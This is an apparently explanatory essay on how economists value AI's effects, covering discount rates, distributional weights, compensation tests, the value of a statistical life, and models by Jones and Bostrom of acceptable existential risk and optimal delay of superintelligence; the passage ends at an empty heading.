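The last row uses the annual rate at which US prices for computers and related equipment rose in the third quarter of 2026. If prices kept rising at that rate, a chip-hour next year would be worth more than one today.

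Governments face a similar choice when they value nature. *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) reports that the UK Treasury decided after an earlier review not to set a separate discount rate for environmental effects. It preferred to improve how those effects are valued, for example by letting their prices rise relative to other goods. Either approach can work, but an analyst who raised the price of nature every year and also used a lower discount rate for it would count its growing scarcity twice.

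### Consumption as the unit

Dollars are an awkward unit for comparing futures with very different growth, because an extra dollar adds less to people's welfare once they are much richer. Economists often report such comparisons in *consumption-equivalent units*. They calculate total welfare in both futures, then find the percentage *g* by which consumption in the baseline would have to change in every year to make people as well off as in the alternative:

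welfare in the alternative = welfare in the baseline with consumption multiplied by (1 + g) in every year

Suppose someone consumes $100 in each of two years, and AI would raise the second year's consumption to $121. If each 1 percent rise in consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and both years count equally, that increase is as good as consuming 10 percent more in both years, because 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21. The gain is 10 percent in consumption-equivalent units.

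Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, use this method to compare AI's economic benefits with the damage from the extra warming it causes. They add AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In one version, AI is about as important as earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year. In the other, AI is like a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100, compared with 1.8 percent in DICE without AI.

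| Permanent change in consumption | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI without extra warming | +7.62% | +87.18% |
| Loss from extra warming, weak climate policy | −1.59% | −23.24% |
| Loss from extra warming, best carbon tax | −0.28% | −0.99% |

With weak climate policy, the extra warming cancels about a fifth of the gain in the first version and about a quarter in the second. The common unit makes these shares easy to calculate, although the gains and the damage occur in different decades and at very different income levels.

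The answer still depends on other judgements in the model. With the low discount rate from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, the smaller gain rises from 7.62 to 47.27 percent, because the model gives much more weight to the distant future, when AI has had longer to raise growth. Under one harsher estimate of climate damage, the less powerful AI with weak climate policy brings a gain of 14.74 percent and a loss of 15.60 percent, so people end up slightly worse off.

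Ye and colleagues also treat the world as a single representative household and leave out the distribution of income, so their percentages can't show whether the people who gain from AI are the ones who suffer from the warming.

An analyst could calculate a percentage for each person and add these up, but the choice of unit would again affect the answer. Suppose a policy raises the consumption of someone who lives on $20,000 a year by 2 percent and lowers that of someone who lives on $200,000 by 1 percent. The changes add up to a gain of 1 percentage point, but a loss of $1,600. Adding percentages gives the poorer person's dollars ten times the weight of the richer person's, even if the analyst didn't intend this.

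## How can one person's gain be set against another's loss?

When an analyst adds up dollars, life-years or percentages, the choice of unit determines how much each person's gain counts. The analyst could instead make that decision openly. Suppose AI raises the income of a household that lives on $200,000 a year by $1,000 and lowers the income of one that lives on $40,000 by $400. Together they gain $600, but the richer household gains 0.5% of its income while the poorer one loses 1%, so it isn't obvious that the change does more good than harm.

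### Why economists tried to avoid the question

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that comparisons of utility between people are not scientific. An economist can observe that someone prefers tea to coffee, but no observation shows that one person enjoys tea more than another. In a 1938 comment, Robbins retold a story about an official in India who explained to a high-caste Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could not see how to prove him wrong. He still thought that governments should treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption rather than a finding.

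Hammitt makes the same point mathematically. Willingness to pay (WTP) shows how a person trades money against other goods, but not how much welfare a dollar brings. If we multiplied all of the poorer household's utility numbers by ten, they would still predict the same purchases, but the household's loss would count ten times as much in a sum of utilities.

An analyst who refuses to compare one person's gain with another's loss can still approve changes that harm nobody, but there are few of those. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule that uses only each person's own ranking of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result.

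### A test that can approve a change and its reversal

Kaldor proposed his compensation test in 1939 to get round this problem. His example was Britain's repeal of its grain tariffs, which hurt landlords and helped people who bought bread. If the winners could compensate the landlords and still be better off, economists could recommend repeal without comparing one person's happiness with another's.

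Two years later, Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can favour a change and then favour undoing it. In this invented example, each of Mia's lessons takes one hour with a teacher and two with an AI tutor, while each of Noah's takes two hours with a teacher and one with an AI tutor. They care only about how many lessons they get. Their town then builds a data centre and loses some of its teachers.

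| | AI hours | Teacher hours | Mia's lessons | Noah's lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| After | 20 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

After the change, Noah could give up one lesson, which would free two teacher hours. AI hours are now plentiful, so Mia could use those two hours for two more lessons. She would be back at four lessons and Noah would have three, one more than he started with, so the change passes.

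Going back to the old resources also passes the test. Mia could give up one of her four lessons, which would free two AI hours, enough for two more lessons for Noah. Noah would then keep the four lessons he had after the change, and Mia would have three instead of two.

Scitovsky's remedy was a fuller test, which approves a change only if the change passes the original test and reversing it fails. Here it approves neither move, so the town no longer keeps switching back and forth, but it still can't tell which option is better.

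Reversals need a large change in prices. In a market where everyone pays the same prices, both of these must be true:

- At the old prices, the new output is worth more than the old output.
- At the new prices, the old output is worth more than the new output.

If prices stayed the same, the two conditions would contradict each other. In the town, AI hours are scarce and expensive at first, while spare teacher hours cost almost nothing. At those prices, going from 10 AI hours to 20 appears to double output. Afterwards teachers are scarce, and at the new prices the old output appears twice as large as the new.

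The shift in income matters too. If Mia had kept twice as many lessons as Noah, the new resources would have given her five and him two and a half. Both would have been better off, and there would have been no case for going back.

A three-month delay to one AI service hardly changes prices or incomes, so an analyst can ignore this problem. It is harder to ignore when AI greatly changes the price of computing relative to some human skills and changes who is rich.

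### Harsanyi's two arguments

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi tried to give comparisons between people a stronger justification. In his first argument, an impartial observer must choose between two societies without knowing who they will be. They have an equal chance of living each person's life, with that person's tastes as well as income. If they maximise expected utility, they will choose the society with the higher average utility.

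If every 1 percent of income adds the same amount of welfare, an observer with an even chance of being either household would reject the change, because they would be as likely to lose 1 percent of their income as to gain half a percent.

The main weakness of the thought experiment is that the observer has to compare lives lived with different tastes. One observer might prefer to be a contented monk and another a driven banker. Robbins could ask how anyone would show which was right, so his problem remains.

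Harsanyi's second argument, the aggregation theorem of 1955, needs no observer. He assumed that each person's choices among risky prospects follow expected-utility theory, that society's choices do too, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is indifferent. He proved that society must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

social welfare = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

Here each u is one person's utility and each a is that person's weight. The result is surprising because none of the assumptions involves adding.

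But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Amartya Sen also objected that the theorem's utilities only describe how people choose under risk. Two people might enjoy money equally while one is more nervous about gambling. The nervous person's utility curve bends more sharply, so the sum treats extra income as losing its value faster for that person, although the two differ only in caution.

### Adjusted incomes and social welfare functions

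Fleurbaey and others avoid utility numbers by adjusting income for people's circumstances. They choose reference circumstances, such as good health, and ask what income each person would need in those circumstances to be as well off, by their own preferences, as they are now. An ill person who has $50,000 a year and would give up to $20,000 of it to be healthy has an adjusted income of $30,000.

The strongest objection is that the choice of reference can determine who counts as worse off. Suppose a healthy person with $35,000 cares less about health and would accept the same illness in exchange for an extra $10,000.

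| | Adjusted income if the reference is good health | Adjusted income if the reference is illness |
|---|---|---|
| Ill person with $50,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Healthy person with $35,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |

The ill person is worse off by the first measure and better off by the second. Good health is the more natural reference, but there may be no natural choice for circumstances such as living in a city or having children.

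A social welfare function ranks outcomes by everyone's well-being. The utilitarian version adds up utilities. It favours giving a dollar to a poor person over a rich one, because the poor person gains more from it, but it gives no weight to how well-being itself is distributed. Robert Nozick objected that it would give nearly everything to a "utility monster", a being who gains far more from every resource than anyone else does.

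The prioritarian version gives extra weight to people who are badly off. It adds up g(u), where g is a function, such as the square root, that rises more slowly as utility increases. Hammitt explains that when outcomes are uncertain, this rule can override a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone faces a choice between a certain utility of 49 and a gamble with equal chances of 100 and 4. Everyone prefers the gamble because its expected utility is 52. But the average of the square roots is 6 for the gamble and 7 for the certain option, so the rule picks the certain option.

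The analyst could instead apply the square root to expected utility, which would approve the gamble. But this creates a different problem, which Hammitt illustrates with a town that wants a bridge even though one unknown resident will die building it. Each resident accepts the small risk, but they would all rather have no bridge than one that cost a neighbour's life. The rule therefore approves a project that will turn out badly no matter which resident dies.

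### Weighting by income

In practice, analysts who compare people openly nearly always use distributional weights that depend on income:

w = (median income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 percent. If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, and if it is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income.

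With a median income of $80,000 and η = 1, the household on $200,000 has a weight of 0.4 and the household on $40,000 has a weight of 2:

0.4 × $1,000 − 2 × $400 = −$400

| η | Weighted gain of the richer household | Weighted loss of the poorer household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $400 | +$600 |
| 0.57 | $593 | $593 | about 0 |
| 1 | $400 | $800 | −$400 |
| 1.3 | $304 | $985 | −$681 |

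The sign of the total changes at an η of about 0.57, because the richer household has five times the income and gains 2.5 times what the poorer one loses, and 5^0.57 is about 2.5. The median affects the size of the total but not its sign, as long as the analyst weights every item.

These weights are accurate only for small changes in income. If a job lost to AI cost the poorer household half its income, $20,000 a year, a weight of 2 would give a weighted loss of $40,000. But each dollar lost reduces welfare more than the one before, and the exact figure for η = 1 is $80,000 × ln 2, or about $55,000. The simple weight would therefore understate the harm by more than a quarter.

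### Where the estimates of η come from

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) cites two estimates. Richard Layard and colleagues arrived at 1.3 in 2008 by comparing people's incomes with how happy or satisfied they said they were, in surveys covering more than 50 countries. Ben Groom and David Maddison got 1.5 for the UK in 2018 by pooling several methods.

Economists infer η from evidence such as how people answer surveys, how they save or insure themselves, and how steeply governments tax higher incomes. Each kind of evidence needs an assumption that is hard to check. Analysts who use surveys assume that a one-point rise means the same to everyone and at every level of the scale. If people find it harder to move from 8 to 9 than from 4 to 5, their answers will level off faster than their welfare does, and the estimate of η will be too high. Insurance choices show only how cautious people are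 about their own money. Tax schedules show what earlier governments thought was fair or could get through parliament, so using them to decide what is fair now is partly circular.

This uncertainty doesn't change the sign of the total for the two households, because every estimate of η is well above 0.57. But if the poorer household lost $150 instead of $400, the total would be +$100 at η = 1 and −$65 at η = 1.3.

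Even with a perfect estimate of η, choosing the weights would still be an ethical decision. If η measures how fast the welfare from an extra dollar falls as income rises, it gives a utilitarian the right weights. A prioritarian would want larger weights for the poor, and someone who thinks people are entitled to what they earn might reject weights altogether. Hammitt notes that researchers could survey the public about what the weights should be, but that using the answers would itself be an ethical choice.

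### What governments do

The 2026 edition of the UK government's *Green Book* uses this formula with η = 1.3. Officials first adjust incomes for the number of adults and children in a household. They must show weighted results next to unweighted ones.

The UK's discounting guidance has used a different value, 1.0, for nearly the same quantity. It assumes that an extra pound will be worth less to people in the future because they will be richer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the Treasury, recommended 1.25 for both discounting and weighting, from a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. At that value, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income. The study also found that departments use weights inconsistently and recommended using them routinely.

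One obstacle is finding out who finally gains. *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a study for the UK Department for Transport, explains that part of the benefit of a new railway passes into prices, wages and rents. If rents go up near a station, some of the commuters' gain goes to their landlords. Batley's team tried to measure how much of the benefit passes on but could not produce figures the department could use. AI presents the same difficulty because much of it is an input to other products. When a law firm saves money with AI, the gain may go to its partners, clients or staff, and each group would have a different weight.

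Batley adds that governments around the world rarely use weights in official work. Hammitt says that the World Bank adopted them in 1980 but apparently rarely applied them.

Circular A-4 sets out how US federal agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version has no distributional weights. A revision in November 2023 added the option of weights that reflect the marginal utility of income, with a suggested η of 1.4. The revision was due to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). The government withdrew it in January 2025 and went back to the 2003 version (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). In April 2025, the White House budget office also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular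 on federal programmes.

Cordes reviewed the draft revision for the government and opposed a single weighted total, because it mixes the size of the gain with judgements about fairness. He wanted agencies to report who gains and who loses, and to leave the weighing to elected politicians. The British rule of showing both weighted and unweighted totals meets much of this objection.

### Adding dollars equally and redistributing through taxes

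Some economists accept that a dollar matters more to the poor but still want to count every dollar equally. They think governments should choose the policies with the largest total gain and help the poor through taxes and benefits.

Hammitt sets out the version Arnold Harberger published in 1978. With η = 1, the poorer household's dollar counts five times as much as the richer one's, so a policy that took nearly $5 from the richer household to give $1 to the poorer would pass a weighted analysis. But if the tax system can deliver that dollar for $1.50, including the damage taxes do to the economy, there is no reason to pay $5 for it. Blocking AI would spare the poorer household a $400 loss but cost the richer one $1,000. Allowing AI and taxing the richer household $600 would cover the same loss and still leave the richer household $400 better off.

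Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979), and later Louis Kaplow, extended the argument. If the government taxes away the whole $1,000 gain at the higher income and pays $400 to each household at the lower income, each income group is as well off as it was without AI, and $600 is left over for tax cuts. People have the same incentive to earn more as before, because the tax only takes back what AI added. By this argument, whenever the unweighted total is positive, AI combined with the right tax change can make every income group better off.

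The argument works for income groups but not for individuals. If AI costs a translator $800 and costs another worker with the same income nothing, their average loss is $400. Tax authorities can't easily tell the two apart, and paying each of them $400 still leaves the translator $400 worse off.

The other condition is that the transfer happens, which an analyst can treat like any other uncertain event. With η = 1, the package is worth −$400 without the transfer. If the transfer happens and costs the richer household $600, that household keeps $400, which counts as +$160. The expected total is positive only if the chance of a transfer is above about 71 percent.

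If no transfer follows, the poorer household loses $400 no matter who is to blame. Defenders could reply that the fault lies with the legislature and not with AI, and they may be right, but the purpose of the analysis is to predict what will happen to people.

### When income moves from labour to capital

Another defence of equal weights is that winners and losers change from one decision to the next, so nearly everyone comes out ahead over many decisions. This argument is reasonable for a long series of road and bridge projects. It would fail if AI kept moving income from workers to the owners of capital, because the same people would lose each time. In Restrepo's model of full automation, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

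Existing taxes would offset only part of such a shift. Suppose the poorer household's $400 is lost wages taxed at 30 percent, and the richer household's $1,000 is investment income taxed at 15 percent. (Both rates are invented.)

| | Change before tax | Change in tax paid | Change after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer household | +$1,000 | +$150 | +$850 |
| Poorer household | −$400 | −$120 | −$280 |
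| Government | | | +$30 |

The government collects only $30 more, but the poorer household would need $280 to be as well off as before. Full compensation would require a new tax or a higher rate, and many countries don't tax gains on shares until the owner sells them. The total gain is still $600, so the government could raise the money. But the people it would have to tax would have become richer, and perhaps more able to resist the tax.

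This doesn't justify blocking AI whenever workers lose. By Harberger's comparison, a transfer is still better than giving up the $1,000 if it is likely or if the analyst can propose it as part of the decision. Equal weights are hardest to defend when the analyst has good reason to think no transfer will follow.

### Gains and losses in different countries

Transfers are least likely across borders, because no government can tax an AI company's shareholders in California to compensate call-centre workers in Manila. National guidance mostly excludes foreign workers from the main analysis. The *Green Book* counts only UK residents, and according to Cordes, the 2003 Circular A-4 reports effects outside the United States separately.

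A worldwide analysis in plain dollars would include everyone but count people in poor countries for less. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, offered 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to leave the site for a month. They carried out a small random share of the choices. The median user wanted $31, and national medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

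In a dollar total, one Norwegian therefore counts as much as five Romanians. It is unlikely that Norwegians enjoy Facebook five times as much. Output per person in Norway was also about five times Romania's in 2020, so with η = 1 the weights would roughly cancel the difference and the two users would count about equally. With η = 1.3, the Romanian would count about 1.6 times as much as the Norwegian. (Prices are lower in Romania, which narrows the real gap in both incomes and valuations.)

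Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the value of nine other digital goods, such as Google Search and YouTube, by asking people to pick the most and least valuable items from short lists and scaling the answers to Facebook's value. All ten goods together were worth $2.52 trillion a year, or about 6 percent of the 13 countries' GDP, and the United States accounted for just over half. But the goods were worth more relative to income in poorer countries. For every extra $10,000 of GDP per person, their value as a share of GDP per person fell by about 2.1 percentage points. When the researchers gave each country equal weight regardless of its number of users, the fall was 1.1 points and the evidence for it was weaker.

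Within countries, people in poorer areas wanted about as much money to give up Facebook as people in richer ones. The researchers conclude that free digital goods reduce inequality in welfare, since the same dollar value is a larger share of a small income. That may well be true, but they had to infer wealth from where users lived, and errors in that measure could hide a real difference between rich and poor users. The sample also leaves out people who don't use Facebook, and none of its 13 countries is among the world's poorest. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

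Weights become extreme when an analysis includes the poorest countries. With η = 1.3, a dollar for a household on $2,000 a year counts as much as about $400 for one on $200,000. A $3 loss to the poorer household would then outweigh a $1,000 gain from AI to the richer one. Few governments act as if they accept such weights, since they spend nearly all their money on their own citizens. An analyst who finds the ratio too high can choose a lower η or count foreigners for less, but either choice needs a separate justification.

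## How can AI's benefits be compared with a risk to life?

A government can try to compensate a household that loses income to AI, but it can't compensate someone AI has killed. Analysts therefore value a risk to life before anyone knows who will die, by finding out what people would give up to be slightly safer.

### A price for small risks

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. In an example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This rate doesn't apply to certain death, since hardly any of them could pay $10 million to avoid it and few would agree to die for that sum.

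Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. Economists compare the pay in jobs with different death rates, allow for other differences between the jobs, and divide the extra pay by the extra risk. Other researchers ask people directly what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The EPA bases its figure on 26 estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30 million in 2022 dollars, with a mean of $10.7 million. The same pair of economists got $1.3 million for the United States, $7.4 million for Australia and $17 million for Japan.

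The EPA admits that these studies date from 1974 to 1991 and that the wage data may contain large errors. Workers may also misjudge the dangers of a job, and those who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than other people do.

Other agencies use other figures. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. In February, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, partly because the guidance seemed to inflate benefits to support the rules the agency wanted.

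### From a 1 percent risk to a share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to the possibility that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, an average American would pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but the payment protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. If people spread it over 20 years, they would pay $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person.

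Jones compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose because about 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, and it is hard to know how many more would have died without them. If giving up 4 percent of GDP (about $3,400 per person) had removed a 0.3 percent risk entirely, it would imply a VSL of only about $1.1 million. Jones himself says there is little sense that the 4 percent was the right amount.

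He therefore builds a model. A typical person divides their income between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending *x*, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption they give up matters exactly as much as the safety it buys:

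u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The risk falls with spending, but only down to a floor:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

δ₀ is the initial risk, and φ is the share of it that spending could remove. To set α, Jones chooses the fraction of this removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
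| Share that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the model's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. With half the initial risk, optimal spending is 8.3 percent. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameter values, and optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. Optimal spending was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

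### Ten years of safety for one year's cost

The baseline result is inconsistent with the model's own value of life. After discounting and allowing for the ten years that will have passed, Jones values a person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. Removing the entire removable risk of half a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's income (0.005 × 120), or 6 percent a year over ten years. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8 percent a year to remove only two-thirds of that risk.

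The cause is a mismatch of units. The equation includes ten years of benefit from safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. To count the cost in every year, we have to divide the right-hand side of the condition for the best *x* by the number of years. In the baseline, the first dollar spent on safety then buys only about 42 cents' worth of it, so the best amount to spend is zero.

| Risk without spending | Jones's formula | With the cost counted every year |
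|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 1%, with some weight on future people | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

After this correction, none of Jones's 11 cases that leave out future people justifies any spending, though one comes very close. By a rough calculation, the best amount to spend would also be zero in about five in six of his random simulations.

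The correction matters less to someone who thinks the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 10 percent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is 15.8 percent of GDP, the same as in the original model at 1 percent. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. A high VSL therefore doesn't justify large spending on a 1 percent risk unless the spending works better than the baseline assumes.

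### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The 2025 model takes it for granted that AI will arrive and leaves out its benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk people should accept to get them. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People should use it until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

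The right-hand side is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left-hand side is roughly 6. The left-hand side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which is the same parameter as η in distributional weights.

If γ is 1, satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. With today's consumption set to 1, the left-hand side is 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, so people should use AI until they are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the annual risk is 2 percent, the right-hand side falls to 5. The value of life on the left is already 6, so people shouldn't use AI at all.

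If γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Utility is 6 today and could never exceed 7. The left-hand side is now 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

With a ceiling, even unlimited wealth would justify only a small gamble. In a second version of the model, AI carries a single risk at the start, and people discount the future at 2 percent a year, half of it because they may die of other causes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, so the gap between satisfaction and its ceiling gradually closes. Total welfare is

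without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325

with unlimited consumption: 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350

The gamble is worthwhile if the risk is below 1 − 325/350, or about 7 percent. With γ at 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. If it halved the death rate from other causes, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years. The discount rate would fall to 1.5 percent, and welfare with unlimited consumption would be 7 ÷ 0.015, or 467. The acceptable risk would then be about 30 percent (1 − 325/467).

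Longer lives matter so much because the benefit is then measured in the same unit as the risk, years of life. More money can raise satisfaction in a given year only from 6 to 7, but each extra year of life adds another 6 or 7 to the lifetime total.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.3 | 15% | 27% | 38% |
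| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The second row, which isn't in Jones's paper, applies the same formula with γ = 1.3, the value the UK government uses for distributional weights. At that value, people would accept about three times as much risk for 10 percent growth as they would at γ = 2. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on how far today's satisfaction is from the ceiling than on whether utility is bounded.

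### New goods raise the ceiling

Trammell argues in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that the welfare ceiling applies to a fixed set of goods and rises when people invent sufficiently different ones. If AI's inventions doubled the ceiling in the example from 7 to 14, welfare with unlimited consumption would be 700 and the acceptable risk would rise from 7 to 54 percent, even if people lived no longer.

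New goods also weaken the argument that richer societies will buy more safety because people with plenty of everything find little else worth buying. Trammell attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the example with γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times a year's consumption. But if the range of goods doubles as well, people have the same amount of each good as before, so an extra dollar is worth as much to them as it was and the ratio stays at 6. If new goods arrived faster than income grew, the ratio would fall, and people would give up a smaller share of their consumption for safety.

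In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said this effect has usually been outweighed in the past. As countries got richer, they generally spent a larger share of income on medicine. He worries that AI could change this by inventing something so enjoyable that people would accept a greater chance of disaster to have it.

### Counting only years of life

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, drops money and compares the options in life-years. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it now is then better than never launching it if

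(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom's rule gives an acceptable risk of 97 percent, compared with the 29 percent that Jones gets for γ = 2 with 10 percent growth and half the death rate. Much of the difference comes from the assumed lifespan and from discounting. Bostrom's rule would give 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, and 44 percent with 1,400 years and a discount rate of 3 percent. Using the death rate for a 1,400-year lifespan in Jones's model, still with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, raises the acceptable risk from 29 to about 50 percent.

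A choice between now and never leaves out the most likely policy, which is a delay. Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to wait while safety research reduces the risk:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research shrinks it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

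| Risk today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is pointless if research makes hardly any progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is fast. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system directly. He advises reaching that point quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work to less careful developers or become permanent.

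The formula exaggerates the cost of a short delay, because it assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of those deaths will come later, when today's young people are old. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. (It would be a little shorter in reality, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.)

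A three-month delay in launching AI would result in about 15 million deaths if a successful launch would have prevented nearly all deaths. Measured in life-years, the delay would still be a net gain if it cut the probability of the AI killing everyone by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom told other critics in the paper's online discussion that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view overall.

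### When the risk is large or everyone shares it

Estimates of the VSL come from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the EPA applies it to reductions of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 percent risk is at least ten times larger. The table, based on the formula with γ = 2, gives an idea of how much this matters. It shows the share of consumption a person would give up for the rest of their life to remove a risk, and how much extra consumption they would need to accept it.

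| Risk of death | VSL simply scaled up | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | No amount is enough |

For a 1 percent risk, scaling up the VSL is fairly accurate if people can spread the payment over their lives. At 10 percent it is badly inaccurate, because people can't give up more consumption than they have. The result then also depends heavily on whether the analyst asks what people would pay to avoid the risk or what they would accept to bear it. If an AI company imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it, asking what they would accept seems fairer. In this example, no amount of money would compensate anyone for a risk above about 14 percent.

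People may also value avoiding a shared disaster differently from avoiding an accident at work. According to the EPA, how people see a risk depends partly on whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic. Studies suggest that choice and control change what people would pay to reduce a risk, but findings differ on the direction and size of the effect.

Jones points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each individual has the same chance of dying. Bostrom's calculation has the same property, so it implies that killing 97 percent of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 3 percent could then live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would find that acceptable. Giving everyone the same chance of being among the survivors would justify the gamble only if people accepted it, and many would refuse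 even a 50-50 gamble between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

### Rich lives and poor lives

People with higher incomes will pay more for safety, so their VSL is higher. Within the United States, the EPA avoids valuing lives unequally by using one figure for everybody, although it raises that figure as the country gets richer.

The problem is worse for a danger that threatens the whole world. If the VSL is proportional to income and an American's is $10 million, someone in a country with $1,700 of GDP per person has a VSL of $200,000. A worldwide total in unweighted dollars would then count one American death as heavily as 50 deaths in that country. Distributional weights with η = 1 would remove the difference, as would a single VSL for everyone.

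Rich and poor people would still want different things under either remedy. With γ = 2, a person with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption. They would use an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 2 percent annual risk of extinction, while the average American would refuse. Bostrom likewise finds that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner. Everyone faces the same risk once someone launches it, so one group has to accept the other's choice.

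### $10 million or $5,000?

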